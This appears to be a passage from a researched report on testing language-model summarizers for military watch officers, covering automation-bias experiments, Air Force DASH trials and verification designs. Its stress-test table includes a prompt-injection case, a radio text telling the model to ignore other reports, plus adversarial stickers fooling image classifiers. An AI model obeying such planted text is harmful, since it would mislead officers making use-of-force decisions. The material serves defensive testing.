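When advice came first, the timers raised the share of bad advice that people followed from 41 to 59 percent, a statistically significant increase. These people's scores hardly fell, because they also saved time by accepting good advice. People without advice did much worse under time pressure, so the AI helped people more when they were hurried.

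An average score can hide the extra errors, though. In 20 minutes at these speeds, a person who saw the advice first would finish about 16 puzzles without timers and follow bad advice about three times. With timers, that person would finish about 29 puzzles and follow bad advice about seven times. The extra correct answers make up for the extra errors in a game, but they may not in a real operation.

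The first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues found no such effect. Its 159 participants each worked both with and without timers, in alternating five-minute blocks. When the advice came first, they followed 51 percent of the bad advice without timers and 56 percent with them, a difference that was not significant. People who had worked with a timer kept working faster after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If military staff react the same way, they could keep rushing during a quiet watch that follows an emergency.

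### Cadets and officers as drone operators

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest military test. Thirty-six cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. In the rest, an attack would put civilians or infrastructure at risk, while holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds, and they made decisions both with and without an AI's recommendation. They saw the recommendation after the details of the scenario but before deciding.

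The type of scenario had a significant effect on how often participants attacked, but the analysis found no significant effect of the time limit or the AI. Participants attacked in 95.8 percent of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 1.8 percent of those where it was clearly wrong and 60.3 percent of the difficult ones.

After each decision, participants rated how responsible they felt, on a scale from −100 to 100.

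| Condition | Average rating | Effect size (partial eta squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI and with AI | 75.2 and 69.1 | 0.25 |
| 15 seconds and 4 seconds | 73.3 and 70.8 | 0.18 |

Partial eta squared compares the variation linked to one factor with the variation left unexplained, and researchers usually call values above 0.14 large. That label can mislead here, because the time limit had a consistent effect across people but moved the ratings by only 2.4 points on a 200-point scale. Salatino and colleagues take the effect as support for the idea that haste may lead to overreliance, but people can feel less responsible without following bad advice.

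The share of attacks is also an indirect measure of reliance. If the AI made some people attack more often and others less often, the average might not change. The published statistics imply that the analysis of attacks used only about 28 of the 36 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

*Split-Second Decisions* measured reliance directly in the same kind of drone task, because some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Cadets and officers were more likely to make the wrong choice when the AI recommended it, but a shorter time limit did not increase this effect. This is the best available evidence that haste does not always make military users rely more on a machine. However, an attentive person could easily see these errors, unlike many of the errors in a fluent summary.

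Participants given 15 seconds may also have been rushed. In the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, a panel of five officers who vetted the difficult scenarios chose to attack only 20 percent of the time, a third of the rate Salatino and colleagues found among participants. The scenarios appear to be the same, since the numbers of each type match. The panel's caution could be due to more experience, but it could also be due to more time to think. If both the 4-second and 15-second trials were rushed, the difference between them would be a poor measure of the effect of haste.

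### When haste favors the machine

A deadline may make people more likely to keep whichever answer they already have, which would explain many of these results. The hurried puzzle solvers who saw the advice first tended to accept it. Swaroop and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered before seeing advice, and giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced their reliance on the machine. The West Point cadets, with 7 or 10 seconds per picture, also answered first. A watch officer usually reads the summary before forming an opinion, so the puzzles that showed advice first are the better comparison.

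In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether they showed the same person. They then saw a simulated face-recognition program's answer and could change their own. The program's help raised their accuracy most at the shorter viewing times, probably because people who had barely seen the faces had little confidence in their own answers.

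When the program was wrong, participants' accuracy fell at every viewing time. They could not check the program's verdict against the pictures, which had already disappeared. Each participant saw only two wrong verdicts at each viewing time, too few to show precisely how haste affects people's ability to catch errors. An earlier experiment by Hua and colleagues found a similar pattern, but the effects were not significant.

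Other experiments show the same benefit and danger. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people searching for targets in a simulated drone task depended more on the machine when they were under time pressure. This improved their results if the machine was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* cites an experiment by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore a reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under pressure, they followed it and did as well or better.

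A deadline can therefore reduce algorithm aversion. If 98 of a model's 100 statements are correct and an officer rejects ten of the 100, at least eight of the rejections are mistakes.

A deadline becomes dangerous when the machine is wrong. Salatino and colleagues describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people accepted or rejected advice on which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. Participants detected fewer of the machine's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. That task is more like reviewing a written recommendation than face matching is, and the effect was in the same direction as in the puzzles.

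### Ten or thirty minutes with a language model

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports the only experiment here that varied both the time available and the use of a language model. Its 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted. They had seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay explaining their decision.

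Some participants could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o throughout, some only in the first or last third of the time, and some not at all. Essays earned points for making valid arguments, citing documents and judging how trustworthy those documents were, and lost points for made-up information and other faults.

| Access to the chatbot | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
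| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the chatbot from the start did best with 10 minutes, while people who began without it did best with 30. This reversal was statistically significant overall, but no two groups differed significantly with 30 minutes. With 10 minutes, people with early or continuous access did significantly better than people with late access, but not significantly better than people with no chatbot.

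The more important finding for a watch officer is that people who had the chatbot from the start opened only slightly more documents while writing when they had 30 minutes instead of 10. People who worked without it, or got it late, opened many more. With 30 minutes, people with continuous access looked at an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for people without the chatbot. Those with continuous access also remembered less of the documents and were worse at judging which ones to trust. An officer who starts from a summary might likewise not use a longer deadline to check it.

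The experiment does not show whether time pressure causes people to miss a model's errors. Zhi and colleagues found no case in their own tests in which the chatbot misrepresented a document, so participants had few errors to catch. The participants were also writing an essay, which is a slower task than reading a warning about a boat.

Suspicion alone may not lead people to check more. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers edited text written by a language model. When an interface pointed out unsupported and missing claims, the researchers trusted the model less but relied on its text as much as before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this partly to limited time and mental effort, although they did not vary how much time the researchers had.

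### Can a person check output built on thousands of data points?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that human review can make generative AI safe for military decisions. Khlaaf, who has led safety audits of AI systems, argues that a model may draw a conclusion from thousands of data points, too many for anyone to check, so having a human in the loop is "not always a meaningful mitigation". A deadline strengthens this argument, because an officer reading one row a second would need 100 minutes to read the 6,000 rows that a radar can produce in ten minutes.

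A reader rarely needs to repeat all of the model's work to check a summary. The reader can check the claim that track 417 was inbound at 24 knots at 14:04 against one row of data. A single drone picture can disprove the claim that the boat is still heading for the harbor, however many reports went into the summary. Officials caught the false report about the Chinese ship once they examined it, though only just before the boarding.

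This reply works only when a claim rests on a few sources that the reader can find. "No other boat is approaching" depends on every track in the area, and a ranking of 1,000 targets depends on how each compares with the others. A database search can look for other approaching boats in seconds, without the officer reading the rows, but it won't find boats the radar missed. Khlaaf's own example is harder to check. Some systems judge a population's mood from its posts and news media, which Khlaaf points out even people would struggle to do. With more time, an officer could read more posts, but there might still be no clear answer to check the model against.

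## Which designs and divisions of work catch the errors?

Military staffs also make mistakes without a language model. In a US Air Force experiment in September 2025, fewer than half of the plans that people wrote were workable, compared with 97 percent of the best AI tool's. But the experiment tested planning, not summaries, and the tool's developers had prepared its data by hand. Automatic checks against source records can remove many unsupported claims from a summary, but they usually miss omissions from the summary and errors in the records. Readers accept fewer wrong answers if they first have to reach their own answer or argue against the machine's, though both take time. Most of this evidence comes from cybersecurity tests and civilian experiments. No one appears to have published a test of these methods on summaries of live sensor data.

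### Soldiers with and without a language model

A fair test of a summarizer compares what the same staff would produce with and without it. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, made this comparison with 29 German soldiers. The soldiers had 50 news articles and 30 minutes to brief a commander on the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. Fourteen of them used deepCOM, a tool whose language model answers questions, names its sources and shortens each article. The other 15 had a keyword search and the first words of each paragraph. Seven experienced analysts, who had no time limit and took almost four hours on average, supplied the correct answers.

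The soldiers with the language model scored significantly higher, and their probability estimates were closer to the experts'. They gained most on questions with short factual answers, while the two groups did not differ significantly on questions that required them to weigh arguments. Both groups answered fewer questions correctly toward the end because time was running out, so a deadline causes omissions with or without AI.

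The tool failed on two trick questions. One asked which other nations had joined the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the correct answer was none. According to Nitzl and colleagues, the model always finds some passage that could serve as an answer. The experiment was small and used news articles, not sensor data, but it is a rare military test of people working with model-written summaries under time pressure.

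### The Air Force planning experiments

The US Air Force has compared people and software in a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Programmers build tools during the experiment, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons, use them in a simulated conflict. A larger version called MASH combined three kinds of tools in May 2026.

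| Experiment | Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what actions are possible against an object | No absolute figures published | 7 times as fast, 3 times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon for each target | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write complete courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% workable | Under 1 minute, 97% workable for the best tool |
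| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 1 assignment in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 assignments in the same time |

According to MilitarySpot, four company teams and one military team took part in DASH 1. Six company teams and one military team took part in each of the others listed. The MASH figures are one captain's estimate, quoted in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026). Official accounts of MASH and of another DASH in July 2026 don't report what share of the plans were workable.

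Officials said the machines made errors about as often as people did in the first two experiments. But after DASH 2, Major General Robert Claude said the fast plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). He said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that a plan might, for example, pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without taking cloudy weather into account. A participating captain said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that tools also sometimes failed to recognize a message. This failure is similar to an omission in a summary.

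Faster tools also give people more to check. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. That is about 300 per problem, which would take a battle manager 50 minutes to check at ten seconds each. About 70 percent of the recommendations from one tool, possibly made by another company, were valid. If a manager looked only at the top three recommendations from such a tool, and each had an independent 30 percent chance of being invalid, there would be a 66 percent chance that at least one was invalid.

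The 97 and 48 percent figures in DASH 3 come from an official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026). Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, explained why the people did so badly in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The organizers had deliberately given them unfamiliar problems, about 20 pages of new material and constant time pressure, while the developers of the best tool had rewritten the briefing material in a form it could process. The comparison therefore favored the software, although real emergencies can also be unfamiliar. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

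The Air Force has not named the companies or said which kind of AI each tool used. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the DASH 1 tools as AI agents. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3, but Ohlund warned that language models may not know military jargon, which suggests that some of the tools used language models. The published results do not cover summaries of sensor data or give the share of unworkable plans that battle managers caught.

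### Linking each claim to its record

A link lets the reader open the record behind a claim without searching for it. In the boat example, "24 knots" would open the radar report from 14:04. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw only three relevant paragraphs judged an answer about 13 seconds faster than people who had the whole article, and they spotted slightly more of the wrong answers.

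But the reader has to open the link, and it leads only to evidence for what the summary includes. A summary that left out the boat's turn could still have a correct link for every sentence. A link to an outdated record, like the one for the school in Minab, would seem to confirm the mistake. DeepCOM always gives its sources, but it still got both trick questions wrong.

Links can also make one source look like two. If a summary said "Radar and the coastal station both confirm", its links would lead to a radar report and a text message. The reader would see that both came from radar track 417 only if the message itself linked back to that track.

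### Filling in sentences from stored values

Developers can also keep the language model from writing numbers by having a program insert stored values into a fixed sentence, such as "Track 417 was 7.0 miles out at 14:04, on course 270° at 24 knots." The program cannot swap two digits or invent a motive, and it takes almost no time. Because the wording stays the same, readers also learn where to look for the speed.

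However, the fixed format leaves out information. *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) compared ways of writing reports on cyberattacks. Fixed templates had an invented-event rate of 5.2 percent, compared with 21.4 percent for a language model with no special restrictions, but they missed important evidence at a rate of 22.5 percent. A template for radar tracks would have no place for the voice on the radio or for a turn that only the drone camera showed.

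A template also repeats any error in the stored values. In 2003, a program that applied fixed rules wrongly displayed the word "missile" on Patriot operators' screens. A mixed design may work better, with a program supplying positions, times and the closest approach while the language model describes the rest.

### DeepFaith: checking a report against its evidence

Phan and colleagues designed DeepFaith to keep a language model's flexibility while removing its unsupported claims. A separate detection program first analyzes activity on a computer network and estimates what stage an attack has reached. DeepFaith turns that program's output into labeled text fields and tells the language model to write a report using only those fields. A checker then divides the report into claims and calculates its precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. If precision is below 0.8, the model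 must rewrite the report.

| Method | Supported claims | Invented-event rate | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 72% | 5.2% | 120 |
| Language model without these controls | 68% | 21.4% | 180 |
| Language model with step-by-step reasoning | 75% | 15.8% | 200 |
| DeepFaith | 92% | 6.1% | 130 |

Without the checker, 86 percent of claims had support, so the checker removed about six of every 14 unsupported claims. The instructions and other controls that steer the model toward supported claims had a larger effect. Without them, the share fell to 79 percent.

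Phan and colleagues define both an unsupported claim and an invented event as a claim with no match in the evidence, yet the templates score 28 percent on one measure and 5.2 percent on the other. The researchers may have calculated the rates differently, or the matching program may have rejected correct statements because of their wording. The main score favors DeepFaith because the system rewrites reports that score poorly on it.

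The threshold of 0.8 is lenient for military use because it allows one claim in five to be unsupported. The bad summary of the boat would fail, but a single correct sentence about track 417 would get a perfect score even if it omitted the turn. A summary with nine supported claims and the false word "armed" would also pass.

The checker also treats the detection program's output as true, so DeepFaith could faithfully report a false alarm. The tests used simulated attacks and Llama 2, a language model from 2023, and did not measure whether analysts made better decisions. Phan and colleagues give no running times, but if a report took four seconds to write, one rewrite would add at least another four.

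A 2025 study by Kramer and colleagues found that fully automatic incident summaries often left out key details and introduced factual errors, while summaries made with human involvement were more reliable. A reviewer who knows the incident can notice that something is missing, which DeepFaith's checker cannot do. But human review is slow. At 25 seconds a claim, a reviewer would need more than four minutes to check a summary with ten claims.

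### Rules and second models

A rule-based checker looks for specific kinds of errors. For the boat, one rule could allow "confirmed" only if two different sensors made the observation. Another could allow "then" only if the second event happened later than the first. These rules would flag two errors in the bad summary in a fraction of a second if the system recorded the origin and time of each report. A weather rule could reject General Claude's infrared weapon, but only if the system had weather data. In DASH 3, people had to introduce weather effects by hand.

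The checker can also withhold an answer. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a system that compares a language model's proposed actions with a network's constraints and with predictions of what will happen, and does not use actions that are not consistent enough with these. A summarizer with the same ability could show the officer the two conflicting reports instead of a confident sentence, but the officer would need extra time to read them.

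A second language model can check wording that no rule covers, such as a claim about the crew's motive. Its value depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 10 of 100 summaries contain a serious error. If the second model catches 80 percent of these errors, two get through. But if it can't detect five of them because it makes the same mistakes as the first model, and it catches four of the other five, six get through. Such overlap is likely, because Kelly and colleagues found that different models tended to fail on the same variants of a question.

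False alarms also take time. If the second model flagged 5 percent of the 90 correct summaries, people would have to review four or five of them. At four minutes each, that would take about 18 minutes.

### Showing the age of data, confidence and reasons

Showing the age of the data is one of the easiest remedies. "As of 14:04" takes less than a second to read, and a program can insert the time automatically. The program should use the time of observation rather than the time of arrival, because in the boat example the two differed by four minutes for the radio intercept. In DeepFaith, removing the controls on time lowered the score for matching events to their times from 0.88 to 0.74.

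Stated confidence helps less, because models use words such as "probably" inconsistently. When Phan and colleagues stopped giving their model the detection program's confidence, the share of supported claims fell only from 92 to 90 percent, but that score does not measure whether the report's wording matched the strength of the evidence. Neither a time nor a confidence figure would show that a recent report was false.

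Explanations can make people more willing to accept a machine's advice without making them better at finding its errors, so they are better suited to reducing undue distrust of summaries than to catching mistakes. A study abstract reprinted by Schneier on Security says that explanations reduced algorithm aversion among Israeli military personnel. DefenseScoop reports that battle managers in DASH 2 also felt more confident when the software gave reasons for its rankings. But in an experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who relied on an AI's explanation missed more than half of the wrong answers.

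### Making the reader think first

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt quick acceptance of an answer, such as checklists in aviation and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research on three forcing functions against language-model hallucinations ("read first", "highlight" and "formulate"), which push people to consider their own decision before relying on the model.

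Asking readers for their own judgment before they see the model's output has the clearest support under time pressure. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment with logic puzzles, hurried people followed less of the bad advice when they had to answer before seeing it, though they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. But in Zhi and colleagues' essay experiment, people who got the chatbot late scored lowest when they had only ten minutes. The method therefore suits work under a deadline only if readers can form a first judgment quickly.

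A watch officer also needs evidence to judge the summary against, so the system could show the map and the latest drone picture for ten seconds before displaying the summary. The officer might then notice the boat's turn, which checking the summary's own claims would not reveal. This would not help the officer notice a fact that neither the map nor the picture showed, such as the radio message.

Another method is to require readers to consider why the AI might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to do this than when they had only ordinary explanations. The methods that worked best were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

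In an experiment for a dissertation on military cyber intelligence, 156 participants worked with one of three aids or none. One aid presented questions that challenged the AI's conclusion, another prompted participants for alternative scenarios, and the third helped them reason about probabilities. The challenging questions worked best, raising decision accuracy 13 percentage points above that of the group without an aid, and they helped more when the evidence was ambiguous. The improvement is large, but it comes from an experiment on cyber intelligence, and officers on a harbor watch would have less time for questions.

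For the boat, the officer could usefully ask, "What would show that it is not attacking?" That could lead the officer to look for a change of course and open the drone feed. But an officer who could see only the summary might only be able to guess.

A forced pause is simpler, because the software only has to block the next step for a fixed time. It gives people time to check a summary without showing them where to look for errors. During a 20-second pause, a boat moving at 24 knots covers 0.13 miles, which would rarely matter when it is six miles away. But pausing for each of 30 summaries in a watch would take ten minutes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* cites evidence that too much interruption adds mental effort and can make people perform worse. A staff could limit pauses to summaries that may lead to actions that are hard to undo, such as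 firing a warning shot.

### Training and the choice of who decides

Giving a person the final decision does not by itself prevent errors. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells them to monitor the catapult launch but keep their hands off the control stick, because the computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. By the same logic, a program should calculate the boat's closest approach, and an officer should decide what the boat's behavior means.

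Kahn argues that armed forces can manage such risks better than companies because they control how their people train and which procedures they follow. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told Defense One that the West Point results suggest training against automation bias "could be effective". This evidence is indirect, because Kahn and colleagues compared cadets with civilians and did not test a training course.

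Experience with a tool may also make people less careful. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began DASH 3 as a skeptic, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and said they increased her trust. Greater trust is reasonable if people can find and correct the remaining problems. But the errors General Claude described after DASH 2 were subtle, and a short experiment with mostly good output gives people little practice finding them.

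A more useful course would give trainees summaries with known errors, including omissions, and tell them afterward what they had missed. It would take hours of off-duty time but add no fixed delay on watch. Training would not shorten the time needed to check a claim against the records, and trained readers still could not tell that an undated record was outdated.

### Where the remedies would have acted in the Chinese ship case

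The false report passed through several steps before US forces prepared to board the ship, and a different remedy fits each one.

| Step | Remedy | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers the analyst's question | A checker compares the claimed cargo with the manifest and the intercepts | The checker accepts an ambiguous entry or a false source |
| The analyst reads the answer | A link opens the record behind the claim, and training leads the analyst to use it | The record itself is wrong |
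| AI turns the answer into a standard report | A template requires the source, its date and a notice that AI helped | Readers ignore the notice |
| Someone reviews the report before release | A second analyst reads the manifest first, then argues that the cargo is harmless | The analyst does not know enough about nuclear equipment |
| Staff plan the boarding | The procedure forces a pause until someone traces the main claim to its source | The source supports a false claim |

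Officials made the last of these checks themselves, but only shortly before the planned boarding. A link to the manifest might have let the analyst check the chatbot's claim in about half a minute. If the cargo entry was ambiguous, a specialist might have needed hours, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that the analyst had to release the report sooner.

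## How could such a system be tested before it is fielded?

A useful test measures the language model and its readers together, because an error usually does harm only if someone acts on it. Testers need thousands of varied trials to show that serious errors are rare, and more trials for every new model, prompt or data feed. US rules do not clearly require such a test for a system that only writes summaries. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI excludes generative AI, and its directive on autonomous weapons excludes systems that are not weapons. No armed force appears to have published a full test of a summarizer on live sensor data. The public record consists of official guidance, experts' proposals and experiments on related tasks.

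### Define the task and the errors that matter

To be testable, the task needs a more precise definition than "summarize the situation for the watch officer." For the harbor, the task might be to state, within ten seconds of each new report and in at most 80 words, where and when each unidentified boat was last seen, on what course, and which reports disagree. The definition should also list what the system must not do, such as recommend a warning shot.

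Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, treat a clear scope as a basic safety condition for AI decision support. They criticize demonstrations in which one language model identifies enemy units, analyzes intelligence, drafts plans and sends commands to drones. Unless users know which of these tasks the model has passed tests on, they are likely to try it on the others. They also want commanders to ask what the operator and the machine can do as a team, and whether the training data supports the system's conclusions. For example, a program that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston might do poorly in Germany, where the landscape differs. A summarizer tested in one harbor could have similar trouble in another.

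Testers then have to weight errors by their consequences. Suppose a commander gives 100 points to a serious error, such as a false report of "armed" or an omitted turn, and one point to a minor error, such as a distance off by 0.1 miles. These numbers are invented.

| | Serious errors per 1,000 summaries | Minor errors per 1,000 summaries | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 40 | 140 |
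| Model B | 4 | 5 | 405 |

Model B makes far fewer errors, but its weighted total is almost three times as high. Commanders should set the weights before they see any results, since afterward they may be tempted to choose weights that favor a product they have already bought.

### Obtain ground truth

Testers need an independent record of what each boat was and did. They can get it in three ways, each with a different weakness.

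| Source | What testers know | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise with position recorders on every boat | Where each boat went and what its crew was told to do | Expensive, with few boats and staged behavior |
| Simulation | Everything about every boat | Radar and video may lack real noise and faults |
| Replayed recordings | What real sensors and radios picked up | Often nobody knows who was on board or why |

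Combining recordings, simulation and exercises works better than using any one of them alone. Testers could insert simulated boats into recordings of real harbor traffic, then confirm the results in a smaller exercise. Probasco and colleagues note that simulation is most reliable where people understand the mechanics and can check the simulation by testing. A simulator can therefore reproduce a boat's motion more reliably than its crew's intentions.

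Testers can also use ground truth to find where an error began. *The Risks, Challenges, and Potential Opportunities With GenAI* (Schaefer, Tomaselli and colleagues, 2026) describes a US Army design in which microphones and ground-vibration sensors pick up a vehicle. One program detects it, another classifies it, and the result can go to a shared map and cue a drone. Generative AI can then explain the data to a person. The paper gives no accuracy figures, but in this design the detection or classification program can fail before a language model writes anything.

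Testers can separate the language model's errors from those of the sensors and detectors by running the summarizer twice, once on the real sensor output and once on inputs they have corrected using the ground truth. If 50 of 1,000 summaries are false in the first run and 20 in the second, about 30 of the errors came from the sensors or detectors, and a better language model might not fix them.

### Score the model alone

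The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2024) presented a framework that first tests the model alone, then the model inside the larger system, and finally its use in realistic missions against realistic adversaries. This order saves money because a model that fails on its own never takes up a crew's time.

Testers should run each scenario several times, since the same input can produce different summaries. They should use the same instructions, reasoning setting and hardware that the unit will use. They can then measure precision, recall and calibration. They can also count each summary that misses the deadline as a failure, rather than rely on the average time, which could be four seconds even if one summary in 20 took 40 seconds.

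The test scenarios must also stay secret. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of other kinds of AI, but much of its advice would suit summarizers too. It requires an independent set of test data that developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. Overlap is harder to rule out for a commercial language model, because the Pentagon may not know all the text the model was trained on. The test set should also include erroneous inputs and unfamiliar conditions.

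According to the manual, testers should also consider how compressing a model to run on different hardware affects it. Compression lowered the scores of three small models in WARBENCH.

### Stress the model with bad information

A summarizer that works well on complete and honest reports may fail when a sensor drops out or an enemy interferes. Testers can change the eight reports on the boat and decide in advance what a good summary would say.

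| Problem | Change to the reports | What a good summary would do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Remove report 8 | State that the latest drone picture dates from 14:01 |
| Late | Deliver report 8 at 14:09 | Give 14:06 as the time of the turn |
| Contradictory | Add a radar report of course 270° at 14:06 | Give both courses and their sources |
| Deceptive identity | Have another boat transmit the fishing vessel's identity | Report that one identity appears in two places |
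| Hidden instruction | Add a radio text that tells the model to ignore other reports | Report the text without obeying it |

The last attack is prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the reports as one stream of tokens, so it may follow a sentence in a report as if it were an instruction. An enemy who can get a message into the model's input may not need to break into the system.

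Enemies can also deceive the sensors. Schaefer and colleagues give the example of a sticker that makes an image program mislabel or miss the vehicle it is on. They also warn that false output can send forces after a threat that does not exist. Tests therefore need to include harmless boats made to look dangerous as well as dangerous boats in disguise.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. If each of the eight reports can be on time, late or missing, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, versions of one scenario. With combinatorial testing, one of the methods the manual mentions, about 15 well-chosen versions are enough to include every combination for any two reports, such as a late radar report with a missing drone picture. They could still miss an error that appears only when three reports go wrong together.

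The scoring has to give credit for appropriate doubt, which WARBENCH's checklist for decision quality did not do. A fair standard for the system is what a skilled analyst could conclude from the same damaged inputs.

### Plant errors and test the crew

The most useful measure of the whole team is how often it acts on a wrong summary:

Chance of acting on an error = chance that the summary is wrong × chance that the reader accepts a wrong summary

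If 2 percent of summaries are seriously wrong and readers accept 18 percent of those, then readers accept seriously wrong summaries 0.36 percent of the time (0.02 × 0.18), or 36 times in every 10,000 summaries. A reader accepts an omission by acting without the missing fact.

The 18 percent figure is close to the rate at which civilians followed wrong AI advice in the West Point comparison. If crews followed wrong advice at the cadets' rate of about 8 percent, the same model would lead to 16 errors per 10,000 summaries. At the 65 percent rate of the students in the flight simulator, it would lead to 130. Those experiments used other tasks, so a force has to measure the rate for its own crews.

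Testers can plant errors in 100 of 1,000 summaries, because waiting for the model to make mistakes would take too long. At an error rate of 2 percent, crews would have to read 5,000 summaries to encounter 100 wrong ones. Testers might change "long object" to "weapon", leave out a turn, or present two messages from one radar track as independent confirmation. The crews should have the same drone feed, source reports, deadlines and other duties as on a real watch.

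The choice of which errors to plant can distort the result. Suppose 2 percent of the model's summaries contain a serious error. Half of these errors are obvious, and readers accept 4 percent of them. The other half are subtle, and readers accept 32 percent, which makes the average 18 percent. If testers plant only obvious errors, they will estimate that the team acts on a serious error in 0.08 percent of summaries, when the true figure is 0.36 percent. The planted errors should therefore copy those the model made when testers scored it without the team.

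Planting too many errors in the test summaries can make crews unusually wary. Testers can check for this by giving some crews long runs of correct summaries and seeing whether they accept more of the errors that follow.

The test should randomly assign crews to handle the same scenarios with or without the tool. Suppose crews make a serious mistake in 1 percent of decisions without the tool and 0.8 percent with it, and wrong summaries cause 0.36 percentage points of the 0.8. The tool would then introduce new mistakes but still reduce the total. The comparison should also count correct summaries that crews reject. If crews rejected 5 percent of the 9,800 correct summaries in 10,000, they would reject 490, though most of these rejections might only cause delays.

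Both groups should have the same number of people. If the force plans to cut staff once it has the tool, the smaller crew should be tested too. Probasco and colleagues warn that the apparent speed of such systems can lead organizations to expect more decisions from fewer people. They cite press reports that Israel reduced human review of its targeting systems' output after October 2023. A trial with crews that check the tool's output carefully would be poor evidence of how a unit would perform if it later stopped checking.

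### How many trials are enough?

A model can get through a test without serious errors by chance. If its true rate of serious errors is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that gives at least a 5 percent chance of this result, called the 95 percent upper bound, is about 3/n.

| Trials without a serious error | 95 percent upper bound on the error rate |
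|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

Showing that a model makes serious errors in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries takes about 3,000 trials with no serious errors. If one serious error occurs, the test needs about 4,700 trials, and if two occur, it needs about 6,300. A perfect result on WARBENCH's 136 scenarios would show only that the serious error rate was probably below 2.2 percent.

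Good models can fail this test too. A model with a true serious-error rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 26 percent chance of making at least one serious error in 3,000 trials. Testers should therefore decide beforehand how they will extend the test after an error. Otherwise, they could keep adding trials until the result looked good.

Similar scenarios weaken the claim because their results are not independent. Suppose testers write 100 scenarios and make 30 versions of each by changing the boat's name or starting distance. If a model can interpret one version, it can probably interpret most of the others. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of versions per scenario and r is the correlation between their results. With 30 versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trials count as only about 194 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from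 0.1 to 1.5 percent.

Running the same scenario again adds even less, because a model often repeats its mistakes, as happened in *Humanity's First Exam*. The 3/n rule also applies only to conditions like those in the test, so three thousand varied scenarios in daylight would provide little evidence about how the system handles infrared video at night.

Measuring the model and the crew separately saves time. At four seconds a summary, 3,000 trials of the model alone take three hours and 20 minutes, while 3,000 crew trials at six minutes a scenario take 300 hours. But testers can estimate how often the crew accepts errors from far fewer planted errors. If the crew accepts 18 of 100, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 12 to 27 percent. With a model error rate of 2 percent, the crew would act on errors in roughly 0.23 to 0.53 percent of summaries. The real uncertainty is larger, because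 the model's error rate is also an estimate and decisions by the same crew tend to be similar.

### Can another model mark the summaries?

Scoring the summaries takes more time than running the model. If each of 3,000 summaries contains ten claims and a person needs 25 seconds to check a claim, checking them all takes more than 200 hours. Testers are therefore likely to use a second language model as a judge.

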